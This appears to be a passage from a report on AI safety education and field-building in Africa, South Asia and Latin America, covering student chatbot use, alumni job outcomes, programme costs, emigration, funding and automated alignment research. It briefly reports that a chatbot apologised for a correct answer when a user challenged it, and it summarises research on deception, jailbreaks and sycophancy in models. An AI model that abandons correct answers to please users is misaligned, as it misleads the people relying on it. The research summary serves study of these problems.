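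Participants distinguished "clearing" an exam from learning the material. Their exams were mostly closed-book and handwritten, and lecturers marked them against their own notes. Students uploaded those notes to a chatbot, asked it to predict the questions, and memorised answers of the right length for two or five marks. One data science student told the chatbot to remove the explanations, because they made memorising harder. Students memorised answers long before chatbots existed, but AI has made it quicker.

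The three-mark questions in the Kerala elective look vulnerable to the same method. A student could have a chatbot write a short definition of accountability, repeat it in the exam, and leave the course no better at noticing when a system harms someone.

No participant could identify an institutional policy on how students should use AI. Some universities limited the share of AI text in a report, to about 5% in one case and 30% in another, or used detection software that students did not trust. Otherwise, each lecturer decided what to allow. One told students to use AI and collect their 20 marks. Another, on hearing a student mention ChatGPT during an oral exam, called in colleagues, mocked the group and demanded an apology letter from the students' parents. Many lecturers said nothing about AI. One graduate took the silence as permission, but others hid their use of AI to be safe.

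The most direct lesson these students took from their university about responsible AI may have been how to avoid detection. Several rewrote AI-generated text to get past detectors, and one asked the model to make its writing "sound more Indian".

The students had learned on their own that models make mistakes in mathematics and invent facts, and one had noticed that a chatbot would apologise for a correct answer if a user challenged it. This gives some support to the idea that people learn about risk by using AI for practical work. But many students felt they had become dependent on AI, and some no longer trusted answers they had worked out themselves. Eight wanted guidance from their lecturers or university, while five, mostly confident users, saw little value in guidance.

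Only two participants were women, and every participant came from an established institution, so the study cannot describe rural or poorly funded colleges. Goutham and Gu did not interview lecturers or administrators, so they may have missed university policies that students never saw, though such policies are unlikely to have taught students much.

Participants thought oral exams were the best check on understanding. Some lecturers allowed AI in assignments but asked students to explain their work in person, and students who expected this put more effort into understanding it. A lecturer could easily do the same in an elective on responsible AI with 30 students, since ten minutes each would take five hours. Doing this for the 5,114 people who registered for the NPTEL exam in 2024 would take about 850 hours.

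## Whether training leads to work in AI safety

Most organisers of non-profit courses, camps and fellowships want their graduates to work in AI safety. Several groups in Africa and Latin America have published what their alumni did next. Very few alumni are known to have paid jobs, and none of the groups published a comparison with similar people who did not take part.

Organisers also count different outcomes as success. These may include a student deciding to work in AI safety, applying to another programme, being accepted or getting a paid job, but only the job is clearly work in the field.

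### Paid jobs

The most detailed alumni figures concern Condor Camp's residential events for Brazilian students. In a proposal to hold a camp in South Africa, Condor Camp reported that 4% of its Brazilian alumni held AI safety positions, 23% had done AI safety research and 25% were working on community building. The team had followed up with its third group after six months and its second after twelve, and 70% of the alumni replied.

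Condor Camp gives these results only as percentages. If all three are percentages of the same group, that group had at least 48 people, allowing for rounding, and 4% of 48 is about two. The proposal gives two examples of positions: research assistant at GovAI, which studies AI governance, and fellow at SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors. The people in those two positions may well be the whole 4%. A SPAR fellowship is also a form of training, so there may have been only one job.

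The research and community work is harder to judge. Two alumni wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at FGV in Rio de Janeiro, which is a solid result for students. But community building often means recruiting and teaching more students, and it only helps if some of them eventually work on AI safety.

In Argentina, BAISH reports that it has been "instrumental" in placing at least five members in full-time AI safety roles, at employers including Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research. The five include BAISH's directors. Some of these jobs may involve bringing more people into the field, since 80,000 Hours gives career advice and Apart Research organises hackathons. More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses, but these figures don't give a placement rate, because the directors may never have taken the courses.

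AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, similarly says its director has supported at least ten people in deciding to move into the field. They include a software engineer at BlueDot and people who have written conference papers. The group has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, but it does not say whether the ten took those courses.

BlueDot Impact claims on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It does not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or give results by country, so the figure doesn't show how likely a graduate in Dhaka or Nairobi is to find one. If it applied to all of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people in a field that BlueDot itself puts at only a few thousand. More likely, the 25% describes a recent group of graduates or includes many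 jobs outside AI safety, perhaps in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches.

Some advanced fellowships appear to do far better. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine of them, mostly in richer countries, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of such work and calls the result only a rough indication. These fellowships also take people who are nearly ready for a job, so it would be unfair to expect 80% from a week-long camp for university students. Clay estimated that another 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

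### Places on further programmes

Condor Camp's South African event in November 2024 had 24 participants. Eight of them (33%) later applied for entry-level openings, including fellowships at Impact Academy and Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening, and two (8% of the participants) reached later stages. Condor Camp does not report that either got a place.

Other results are more encouraging. Six participants started the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two participants, possibly among those six, worked on evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute through the Cape Town non-profit. This was probably the closest anyone came to doing AI safety work itself, though Condor Camp does not say how long the work lasted or whether it was paid.

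BAISH has helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes. Its list includes at least 25 places, so some members must have been on more than one programme. Eight of the places were at ML4Good's introductory bootcamps, and four each were at SPAR and MARS, another mentored research programme. BAISH also runs its own research fellowship, AISAR, which had six scholars in the second half of 2025 and is expanding to 15. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, AISAR comes closer than any other programme in the region to taking an interested student step by step to a first publication. The larger intake shows that BAISH can find money and candidates, but it doesn't show what the first six scholars did afterwards.

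Figures from different organisations overlap because the same students often move from one programme to the next. At impactRIO, a student group in Rio de Janeiro, 26 people completed at least one course in roughly the group's first year. Eleven organisers and members applied to Condor Camp and five got in, while eight applied to ML4Good and three got in. Anyone accepted by both would be an alum of three programmes, and all three could count that person's first job as a success.

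Similarly, one graduate of Carreras con Impacto, a Latin American mentoring programme, was accepted by ML4Good and co-founded a Colombian AI safety initiative. That career probably did more for the field than dozens of completed courses, but it is hard to say which programme deserves the credit.

Short events bring in more newcomers. In June 2026, AI Safety México held a weekend hackathon in Mérida and Guadalajara as part of a larger event that Apart Research organised across the Global South. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended, and none had previous research experience in AI safety. They submitted 19 projects, and Apart chose one for its fellowship, which is a respectable result for a weekend but still several steps from a job.

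### The most selective fellowships

From January to April 2026, the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town supported research on how AI systems and people can work together, and on related safety problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one in 100 applicants won a place. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so at most four were from Africa if each is counted under one country.

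The announcement covers the fellows' research, their mentors and a closing showcase with more than 80 guests. It doesn't cover what the fellows did next, though it came two months after the fellowship ended, which would have been early to ask. AI Safety South Africa, which ran the programme, had said the applicants included people from Oxford and Stanford and people who had published papers at leading machine learning conferences. If many of the ten fellows go on to good research jobs, that will partly reflect how strong they already were.

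Several other selective programmes have published very little about their results. In a funding request, Kenya's ILINA Program mentions a "creditable record" of helping Africans to join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers. Axiom Futures describes the design of its 2024 pilot in India without saying what happened to the fellows.

Impact Academy, which set up Axiom Futures, also offers a fellowship that would be easy to evaluate. According to its *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, fellows will spend three to six months working at leading AI safety organisations, which may then keep them on. Impact Academy would only have to report how many fellows started and how many stayed.

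Oliveira told Gaspar in an interview that ML4Good's founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and concluded that the bootcamp produced the most full-time commitments to AI safety for the money. The interview doesn't include figures on how many people made that commitment or kept it, but ML4Good probably has useful data, because participants agree to complete surveys after the bootcamp.

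### Missing replies and shifting bases

In Gelves (2026), *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey (88%) were trying to move into AI safety. Another 17 attendees didn't answer, so the share among all 33 could be anywhere from 42% to 94%. The people who enjoyed the weekend most were presumably the most likely to answer. Gelves, the main organiser, advises readers to take the result with "a pinch of salt". The survey also measured people's intentions soon after an exciting weekend, and these may fade by the time job applications are due.

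In its Brazilian results, Condor Camp reports that 32% shifted towards AI safety careers. If that is a share of the 70% who replied, the same calculation gives a range of about 22% to 52% for everyone in those two groups.

Bases can also change between two surveys of the same group. Before and after the South African camp, Condor Camp asked participants what might stop them from entering the field. Its percentages imply 25 people, one more than the number who took part. Some of the ratings at the end imply only 18 replies. If the final question about obstacles also had 18 replies, the results look quite different:

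| Worry | Before the camp | After, as reported | After, if 18 people replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing enough | 15 people (60%) | 8 people (32%) | 44% |
| Lack of contacts | 11 people (44%) | 9 people (36%) | 50% |
| Unclear career path | 11 people (44%) | 8 people (32%) | 44% |
| Funding | 5 people (20%) | 10 people (40%) | 56% |

On the reported figures, three of the four worries became less common. Assuming 18 replies, only the worry about knowledge did, and the number of people unsure about their career path stayed the same. Nobody outside Condor Camp can tell which version is right. Worry about funding increased in both, which may be a sign that the camp worked, because participants had learned how few paid openings there are. Condor Camp had planned $8,000 in project grants for participants after the event, but its list of actual spending does not include any.

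Leaving out dropouts can also make results look better. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, trained 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 completed the programme. If five of those graduates found jobs in the field, the group could report a success rate of 23% of graduates or 12.5% of everyone who started. BlueDot's 25% is a share of graduates, so it excludes anyone who quit.

Even well-funded programmes have trouble following up with alumni. MATS, a large research fellowship in the United States, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. In most of its recent groups, at least 90% of those who replied reported working for an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Surveys by programmes with a few volunteers and no research staff are likely to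 be at least as biased.

### What a new researcher costs

The cost of a place ranges from the price of a few meals to a substantial salary:

| Programme | Length | Cost per participant | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety México hackathon, 2026 | 3 days | About $35 | Free venues and volunteer organisers |
| Bogotá hackathon, 2026 | A weekend | About $104 | Excludes the organiser's time and Apart's central costs |
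| ML4Good bootcamp | 8 to 10 days | About €1,500 | Average budget of €30,000 for 20 people, including teachers |
| Condor Camp South Africa, 2024 | 7 days | About $2,540 | One camp's spending only |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | About $20,500 | Planned cost, 46% of it for stipends |

Condor Camp's South African event is the best worked example because the team published both its spending and its participants' next steps. The team gives the total as $61,004, or about $2,540 for each of the 24 participants. The listed items add up to $66,436, or about $2,770 per participant, and the team does not explain the difference. Using the stated total, the camp cost about $30,500 for each of the two people who reached a later stage of selection for a further programme.

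Training a new safety researcher costs more than $2,540, because most participants did not become one. The $30,500 figure is also too low, because people who reached a later stage did not necessarily win a place, and a fellowship may not lead to a job. Anyone who did win a place would need more training before becoming a researcher, perhaps at the $20,500 that Cape Town budgeted for each fellow.

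The total also covers only one event. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 for Condor Camp's work with Brazilian students, and later recommended another $652,465. The grants may have paid for several camps and other activities, so dividing them by the number of alumni would be misleading. But they show that finding students, developing a curriculum and employing staff between camps cost far more than a week's food and accommodation.

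The figures also leave out some benefits. The six students who started university groups may each bring in several others, and more students may later do well in selection, as two already have. If so, the true cost per researcher could be lower than $30,500.

The largest uncertainty is how many participants would have entered the field without the camp. Suppose the camp cost *C* and had *N* participants. Let *p* be the share who became safety researchers, and *q* the share who would have done so anyway. The cost of each additional researcher is then:

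*C* ÷ (*N* × (*p* − *q*))

If both of the people who reached a later stage became researchers, *p* would be two in 24. If one of them would have become a researcher anyway, the camp produced one extra researcher for $61,004. If both would have, it produced none, and the cost per extra researcher can't be calculated. The published figures fit either case, because Condor Camp measured something close to *p* and nobody has measured *q*.

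### What would have happened anyway

Condor Camp asked participants in its latest Brazilian camp how likely they were to have achieved similar outcomes without it, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The camp had 17 places for Brazilians, so this was probably no more than 14 people. They were also poorly placed to judge, because a student who has just discovered a subject at a camp cannot easily imagine finding it through a friend or an online course six months later. Most people would also hesitate to tell their hosts that a free trip had made no difference.

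The way programmes choose participants makes this problem worse. ML4Good receives 130 to 150 applications for a typical bootcamp, interviews about 40 people and accepts 20, mainly for their motivation and plans. In Bogotá, 179 people applied for about 40 places, and Gelves gave priority to those who had already engaged with AI safety. People with strong motivation and a clear plan are likely to make good use of a place, but they are also the most likely to enter the field on their own, so selecting them can raise a programme's success rate while reducing the difference it makes.

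Condor Camp recognised this danger in its South African proposal and planned to select students who were new to AI safety. That probably makes any success more likely to be due to the camp, but also means that fewer participants are likely to succeed. A funder who compared programmes only by the share of alumni with jobs would therefore favour those that recruit people who need the least help.

The organisers of a 2022 online course on alignment tried harder to separate the two. They had admitted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, after checking everyone's online profiles and sending out a survey, they had found 123 working in the field roughly full-time, 105 more than before. The original applications showed that 85 of the 105 had already hoped to work in AI safety and had at least a tentative plan. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and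 the organisers concluded that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. This works out to roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The higher figure probably understates the course's value a little, since the course may have helped some of the other 85 find a job sooner or do it better. The organisers judged the 20 cases themselves and did not publish results by country. Still, any programme that keeps its application forms could do the same check.

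If a fellowship has ten places and about 1,000 applicants, training one more applicant may change who gets a place without increasing the number of researchers. The fellowship gains only if the newly trained person is better than the one who missed out. In autumn 2025, AI Safety South Africa had money for six fellows, room for up to nine more and far more applicants than it could take. Money limited the size of the group, so another introductory course would not have made it larger.

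Defenders of introductory training can reply that strong candidates help attract money. Cape Town ended up with ten fellows instead of six, and impressive applicants may have helped persuade donors. Alumni can also do useful work outside formal fellowships, such as testing models in local languages. But to show that a programme adds people to the field, its organisers need evidence that alumni did more than take places from other qualified applicants.

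### A fairer test

The most practical test would follow applicants who only just got into a programme and those who only just missed out, because the two groups should have similar ability and motivation on average. If those accepted are much more likely to be working in AI safety two years later, the programme is probably the reason.

ML4Good interviews about 40 people for 20 places, so it could test whether its bootcamps lead to work in AI safety by scoring every interview and comparing the ten lowest scorers it accepts with the ten highest scorers it turns away. One bootcamp would be far too small a sample. If 20% of the accepted group and 10% of the rejected group entered the field, that would be two people and one person, a difference that could easily be luck. But ML4Good was running 12 bootcamps a year when Oliveira gave the interview. A full year would provide 120 people in each group,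 and at the same rates 24 accepted and 12 rejected applicants would enter the field. If the bootcamps had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time.

MATS already scores its applicants, but its mentors' ranked lists would be more useful for measuring the fellowship's effect, because they show who received the last offers and who was first on the waiting list. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme, and on the main research track roughly the top 600 by score went on to apply to individual mentors. Comparing people just above and below that cutoff would not reveal much about the fellowship's effect, because MATS made only about 120 offers and most people above the cutoff never got one.

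A bootcamp could also assign places by lottery, as Nigeria's 3MTT could. ML4Good might accept its ten best interviewees, then fill the other ten places at random from the next 20. Some applicants would miss out anyway, so this would be hard to call unfair.

Job training offers a partial precedent. Generation's *Measuring What Counts* describes a study in India by the research firm Mathematica, which compared Generation's graduates with people from government programmes for similar jobs. It found that 66% of Generation's graduates had work within 90 days, against 21% of the others. This comparison is much better evidence than a placement rate alone, but the two groups may have differed before the training began, a doubt that assigning places by lottery would remove.

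Any such test would have to track both groups in the same way. Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a programme's emails, so researchers would need to search public profiles for everyone and perhaps pay for survey replies. They would also have to record any other training people received. An applicant rejected by ML4Good may take a BlueDot course or join a local hackathon instead. The comparison would then measure the bootcamp's effect relative to those alternatives, which is smaller than its effect relative to no training. The results would apply best to borderline candidates, since the strongest applicants would always be admitted.

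The organisers should also define success in writing before anyone applies. A reasonable definition would be that, two years after the programme, a participant is doing paid work at least half-time on preventing AI accidents, misuse or loss of control. The organisers could count field-building jobs and further fellowships separately, and report results for each country as numbers of people out of everyone who started.

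## Whether trained people and programmes stay

If a graduate from Buenos Aires takes a safety job in London, Argentina may lose a future teacher. BAISH accepts this, since it wants to prepare Argentines for useful positions, "be it locally or abroad". Organisers who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe will usually call the move a success if the graduate can do more in London. Those who want to build a regional field have reason to worry if graduates leave every year, because each new group of students will have to look abroad for a supervisor.

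### Leaving and staying

Some safety work happens only inside the companies that build the most capable models. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It distinguishes researchers, who try out safety ideas, from engineers, who build them into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, nobody can study the engineers' work from outside. A Kenyan engineer at one of these companies in San Francisco can fix a fault before release, which also protects users in Nairobi. Someone who finds the same fault while working in Nairobi has to persuade the company to act.

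But companies mostly fill those engineering jobs from their own staff, and the work requires years of industry experience, so the argument is much stronger for an established engineer than for someone who has just finished a bootcamp.

The argument for retaining trained people is mainly about teachers. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), African data scientists and academics often move to Europe or North America for better facilities, steadier funding and higher pay, and relatively few AI professors remain. Okolo and Raji add that this migration weakens a country's capacity to develop AI. Those who leave might otherwise have advised ministries or supervised theses.

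Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras shows how much one senior person can do without emigrating. Besides teaching both the free NPTEL course and the paid certificate, Ravindran contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Few graduates will ever have that much influence, and those who might are at least ten years away from it. Still, a region that loses most of its promising graduates will have fewer such people later.

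Someone who spends three years at a foreign laboratory and then comes home to teach would satisfy both sides. Others may be able to work for foreign organisations without leaving home. BAISH has helped members, including its directors, into full-time jobs with organisations such as Apart Research, and the directors have donated money to pay staff in Buenos Aires. If the directors work remotely, Argentina has kept them as organisers and also gained their foreign salaries.

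### Where people go

Nobody appears to have published figures on where AI safety researchers come from and where they end up. Broader figures, on people in AI and on graduates in general, show many moving to a few rich countries. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate by MacroPolo, an American think tank, that 42% of "top-tier AI research" moves abroad. They presumably mean researchers. The estimate is not specific to the Global South.

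*Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026) covers graduates of elite institutions in all subjects. Of those who had moved abroad, 38.4% were in the United States, 7.9% in the United Kingdom, 6.8% in Canada and 5.2% in the United Arab Emirates. These shares exclude graduates who stayed at home, so they cannot show how likely an IIT graduate is to leave.

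The gap may grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the United States, Britain, China and several European countries were rapidly increasing their recruitment of AI specialists, and some had opened immigration routes for them. More hopefully, a 2021 article by Okolo and Raji lists Bangalore, Johannesburg, São Paulo and Lagos among emerging AI hubs, though the list concerns AI in general.

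The large fellowships could provide much better evidence. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers the education of applicants to five rounds of the fellowship, but not their nationality or where they live. On its website, MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but doesn't break this down by country. It pays for some fellows' visas, so it must know roughly how many come from abroad. If it published fellows' home countries and where they live two years later, people could use the data to debate emigration.

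### From a free course to a job abroad

Language is the first of several obstacles for a computer science graduate in Kano or Lima who has finished an online course and wants to work in the field. Most of the reading is in English, and so are the applications and interviews. A graduate who learned machine learning in Spanish may understand it well and still write a weaker application than a native English speaker.

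In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, employers wanted people who could lead projects independently from the start. Applicants could show this with years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects". Newcomers have to build those projects unpaid and in their own time, which is harder for anyone who works long hours to support a family.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS was somewhat less selective for summer 2026, with about one offer for every 18 applicants. One African moving into AI safety policy wrote of repeated rejections and wondered whether location played a part. With acceptance rates this low, many applicants would be rejected repeatedly even if selectors ignored location, so only acceptance rates by country could settle the question.

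Successful applicants then need a visa. Most MATS fellows in summer 2026 were due to work in Berkeley, with London as the fallback for those who could not enter the United States, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. The 12-week fellowship is full-time, but in 2025 MATS let some exceptional candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week instead of 40. Those who needed a J-1 visa, which the United States gives to exchange visitors, could work part-time only from Britain or remotely.

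For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows a $19,200 stipend and free housing and food, and pays for travel and, if they need one, a J-1 visa. This makes money less of an obstacle for people who get a place, but the stipend ends after 12 weeks. Of 647 people counted who had been on late-stage AI safety fellowships, 139 had done at least two, presumably sometimes with unpaid months in between. Someone who gave up a secure job in Lima for the first fellowship takes a bigger risk than someone who can move back in with parents in London. A permanent job abroad usually requires another visa.

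References are probably the least visible obstacle. The employers MATS interviewed cared most about having worked with a candidate or hearing praise from a colleague they trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A professor in Dhaka may know a student's work better than anyone, but an employer who has never heard of the professor will not give the praise much weight. In the MATS survey of alumni, which allowed more than one answer, 32 people credited the fellowship with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A free online course can teach many of the same skills but does much less to strengthen a résumé or provide connections and references.

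Employers rely so heavily on references because they have few senior people to supervise beginners. Each senior person can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations choose people who need little help, even when they have money to hire more. Outsiders could meet senior people at conferences, but the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that visa rules and costs often keep qualified researchers from poorer countries away.

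MATS recommends that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. Local programmes could easily do the same, but foreign employers would not know how strict a mentor in Buenos Aires, for example, is. They could come to trust the mentor's evaluations after hiring several people the mentor had evaluated.

### Cape Town as a place to meet

In its funding request for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, AI Safety South Africa said Cape Town offered "options for international researchers facing restrictive visa requirements", lower costs than Britain or the United States, and a high quality of life. It also wanted to meet growing demand for safety researchers at three South African universities.

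The idea is to hold the fellowship in a country that more fellows can enter. A researcher who cannot get a visa for Berkeley can still spend three months with other fellows, local research managers and mentors from well-known institutions. Fellows came from Sudan, India, China and Brazil, so the plan can work for at least a few people. But AI Safety South Africa did not compare visa rules, and South Africa also requires visas from many nationalities. Condor Camp listed visa agents among the costs of its camp in South Africa.

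Cape Town also had far less money per person. Its planned budget provided each fellow with a stipend of about $9,400 and about $400 for computing. MATS offers $24,000 of computing for a fellowship of similar length. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the company Lambda provided computing for the Cape Town fellows, so they probably had more computing than the budget suggests.

Whether this builds a South African field depends on who stays after the visitors leave. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, none affiliated with an African institution. Fellows who need a reference or advice a year later will mostly have to write to mentors in Pittsburgh, Toronto or Singapore. The local research managers may matter more in the long run, because they gain supervising experience that they can use with the next group.

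South Africa also has trouble keeping researchers in other fields. *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025) asked 146 people why they planned to leave the country after their 2022 positions. Of these, 23% cited a lack of support for research, such as funding, and 16% cited better facilities, technology or researchers elsewhere. One postdoc would leave only as "an absolute last resort" and after finding a job abroad, so permanent posts might keep people like that.

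Cape Town has a better chance of creating such posts than most cities in these regions because its African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security belongs to a university. The hub still depends on foreign money, but a university can keep lecturers and doctoral students after a grant ends if it decides to pay for them.

### Two programmes that closed

Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City have both closed, and neither appears to have published a reason.

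Condor Camp began as a research project by a Brazilian employee of Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation. After a pilot and a year of experiments, a new director took over. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, the camp remained under the organisation's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity handles a project's money and legal affairs. The Brazilian who had the idea later joined an American think tank.

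Condor Camp's last camp with published results took place in South Africa in November 2024. One member of the team left the organisation while it was preparing that camp, and South African partners took over more of the work. The published information does not establish why there are no later results. Condor Camp may have run out of money or staff, or its organisers may have decided that other work was more useful.

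The AI Futures Fellowship ran for eight weeks in January and February 2024 at ITAM, a private university. Fellows wrote research reports with a mentor and, according to the fellowship's announcement, could meet AI researchers who were visiting Mexico City at the time. The programme's two main staff members were both from Colombia. ITAM hosted the programme, but a community of visitors lasts only if someone keeps funding their return.

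Other organisations have been more open about closing. Arkose, a non-profit that encouraged experienced machine learning specialists to move into safety, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Although 78% told Arkose that the first call had sped up their involvement, Arkose closed for lack of money after applying to all the major funders in the field. This shows that a programme with good survey results can still fail to find a funder, though it does not explain what happened in Brazil or Mexico.

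### A few foreign funders

The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American safety work estimated that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given roughly $800,000 to build the field there. The real figure is higher. Just four grants, published by Open Philanthropy and in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025), add up to about $1.42 million:

| Recipient | Amount | What became of the programme |
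|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, 2023 | $301,197 | Closed |
| Condor Camp, 2024 | $652,465 | Closed |
| Research programme at ITAM, apparently the AI Futures Fellowship | $390,155 | Closed |
| AI Safety Argentina (AISAR) scholarships, 2025 | $77,000 | Expanding from 6 to 15 scholars |

About 95% of this money went to the two programmes that have closed, and almost none went to an organisation that still trains people in the region. Alumni of both programmes may still be working in the field, so the money was not necessarily wasted.

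Programmes that depend on so few donors are fragile, because a donor can change course for reasons unrelated to Latin America. Open Philanthropy stopped funding university AI safety groups directly and passed most of them to Kairos, another organisation that builds the field. The managers of the Long Term Future Fund stepped back and decided to close it, although its parent organisation has opened a new fund for similar work. Applicants can still find funding after such changes, but they have to learn what a new funder wants, and a small group may run out of money in the meantime.

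The mapper also says that when American donors linked to effective altruism pay for nearly every safety programme, local universities worry about looking like branches of someone else's movement. This makes them less willing to provide the permanent posts that would reduce their dependence on those donors. National science councils in the region fund AI research, but the mapper could not find any money they had set aside for safety.

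Programmes that win grants may still be unable to use them to pay staff. BAISH, which has 16 volunteers, could spend its earlier grants only on day-to-day costs, not salaries. Its directors' donations paid for a part-time operations manager and some community managers. Volunteers can run a weekly reading group for years, but they are more likely to leave when they graduate or find a demanding job, and a student volunteer cannot usually supervise research.

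BAISH therefore asked for at least $27,000, enough to employ a full-time community manager and a part-time operations manager for six months at a full-time rate of $3,000 a month. Its funding page lists a grant of that amount, so it may now have the money. But few experienced people would leave a secure job for a six-month contract.

### The missing laboratory

The mapper found no university laboratory in Latin America that works mainly on technical AI safety and has its own academic posts and computing power. Researchers in Buenos Aires and Goiás have produced good work without one. But people who write a paper at a hackathon usually go back to their other commitments afterwards. A laboratory can keep their code, repeat the experiment on newer models and give the next student a related problem. It also gives people who trained abroad somewhere to apply if they want to return.

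The University of Buenos Aires may be closest to having one. The $77,000 grant for AISAR paid for a six-month programme at its Institute of Computer Science, where students work with established researchers from the university. Those researchers will presumably still be there when the scholarships end, but they have other subjects to teach and study.

At BAISH's rate of $3,000 a month, $1.42 million would pay four senior people for almost ten years. This comparison is rough because it leaves out computers and university overheads, and some researchers would want higher pay. Open Philanthropy also could not have set up a laboratory in 2023 with money alone, since somebody with enough experience would have had to lead it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar difficulty with computing centres in poorer countries, which might help produce specialists or might stand unused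 because there are too few specialists to run them. Still, a funder that wants people to stay could offer a returning researcher a five-year post before paying for another camp.

### What is left for newcomers

AI systems are taking over some of the research that fellowships train people to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without greatly reducing its general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

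These methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers, and agents that started from the humans' ideas did no better than those that didn't. A beginner's suggestions would presumably help even less. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could check whether a change had worked. To test for deception, someone first had to decide what counts as deceptive and write questions that detect it.

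Employers interviewed by MATS predicted that they would need fewer junior technical staff for routine work within two to five years. They expected to value people who can choose good research questions, direct AI systems and deal with other people. They also found that senior engineers were better at using AI to write code, because they noticed bad designs that juniors tended to accept. The predictions come from a small group, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar report from 2024 had been.

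Job advertisements suggest the same, although they cannot show that AI is the cause. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that research fellowships would produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026. The advertisements are a small part of a year's hiring, and many jobs are never advertised, but most of those graduates will probably not find a junior research job quickly.

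Introductory courses still have some value to employers. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI recommended programmes for building skills, and BlueDot's courses came first. Anyone with a good internet connection can apply for these courses. The other five programmes were more selective fellowships, including MATS, and none of them is based in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

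Newcomers in these regions may have better prospects where good tests do not exist yet. The mapper found no Spanish safety test as large as the Brazilian MiJaBench and no test of jailbreaks or hate speech in any indigenous language of Latin America. An automated researcher cannot reliably improve a model's behaviour in Quechua until a Quechua speaker has worked out which answers are harmful. This advantage could shrink as models get better at judging answers in more languages, and newcomers can build a career on it only if someone pays for the work.

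Graduates could also run organisations. By one estimate, field-building programmes lead to only five to ten hires a year of generalists who can do this, far fewer than the number of people who finish research fellowships. BAISH already had a promising candidate for its new posts, but named failure to find the right person as the most likely reason the project might fail. A graduate who can manage a budget, recruit mentors and negotiate with a university might do more for Argentine AI safety than another junior researcher, but most fellowships teach none of these skills.

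Automation could also make it harder to train senior researchers. People usually learn which experiments are worth doing through trial and error. If AI runs all the experiments, beginners will need another way to develop that judgement, and those outside places like Berkeley may have fewer experienced colleagues to ask. A group in Lagos or Bogotá could give students the plans and results of AI-run experiments, some with hidden mistakes, and have them decide which findings to trust before a mentor reveals the answers. One experienced researcher could prepare the exercise for a whole class, even from abroad.

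## Whether teaching changes policy

Even where few graduates find paid safety work, teaching could matter if it changes what governments do. Officials who take a course may write better rules or buy safer systems. Students may later join a ministry and apply what they learned. Governments may ask lecturers for advice. If enough voters understand AI, politicians may have to respond to their concerns.

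Courses for people who already hold power should show results much sooner than student programmes. An official can use a lesson on public purchasing the following week, while a student who finished a reading group in 2024 may need ten years to reach a post with any influence over laws. Most student programmes are therefore too new to be judged by whether their alumni have become ministers.

### Courses for officials

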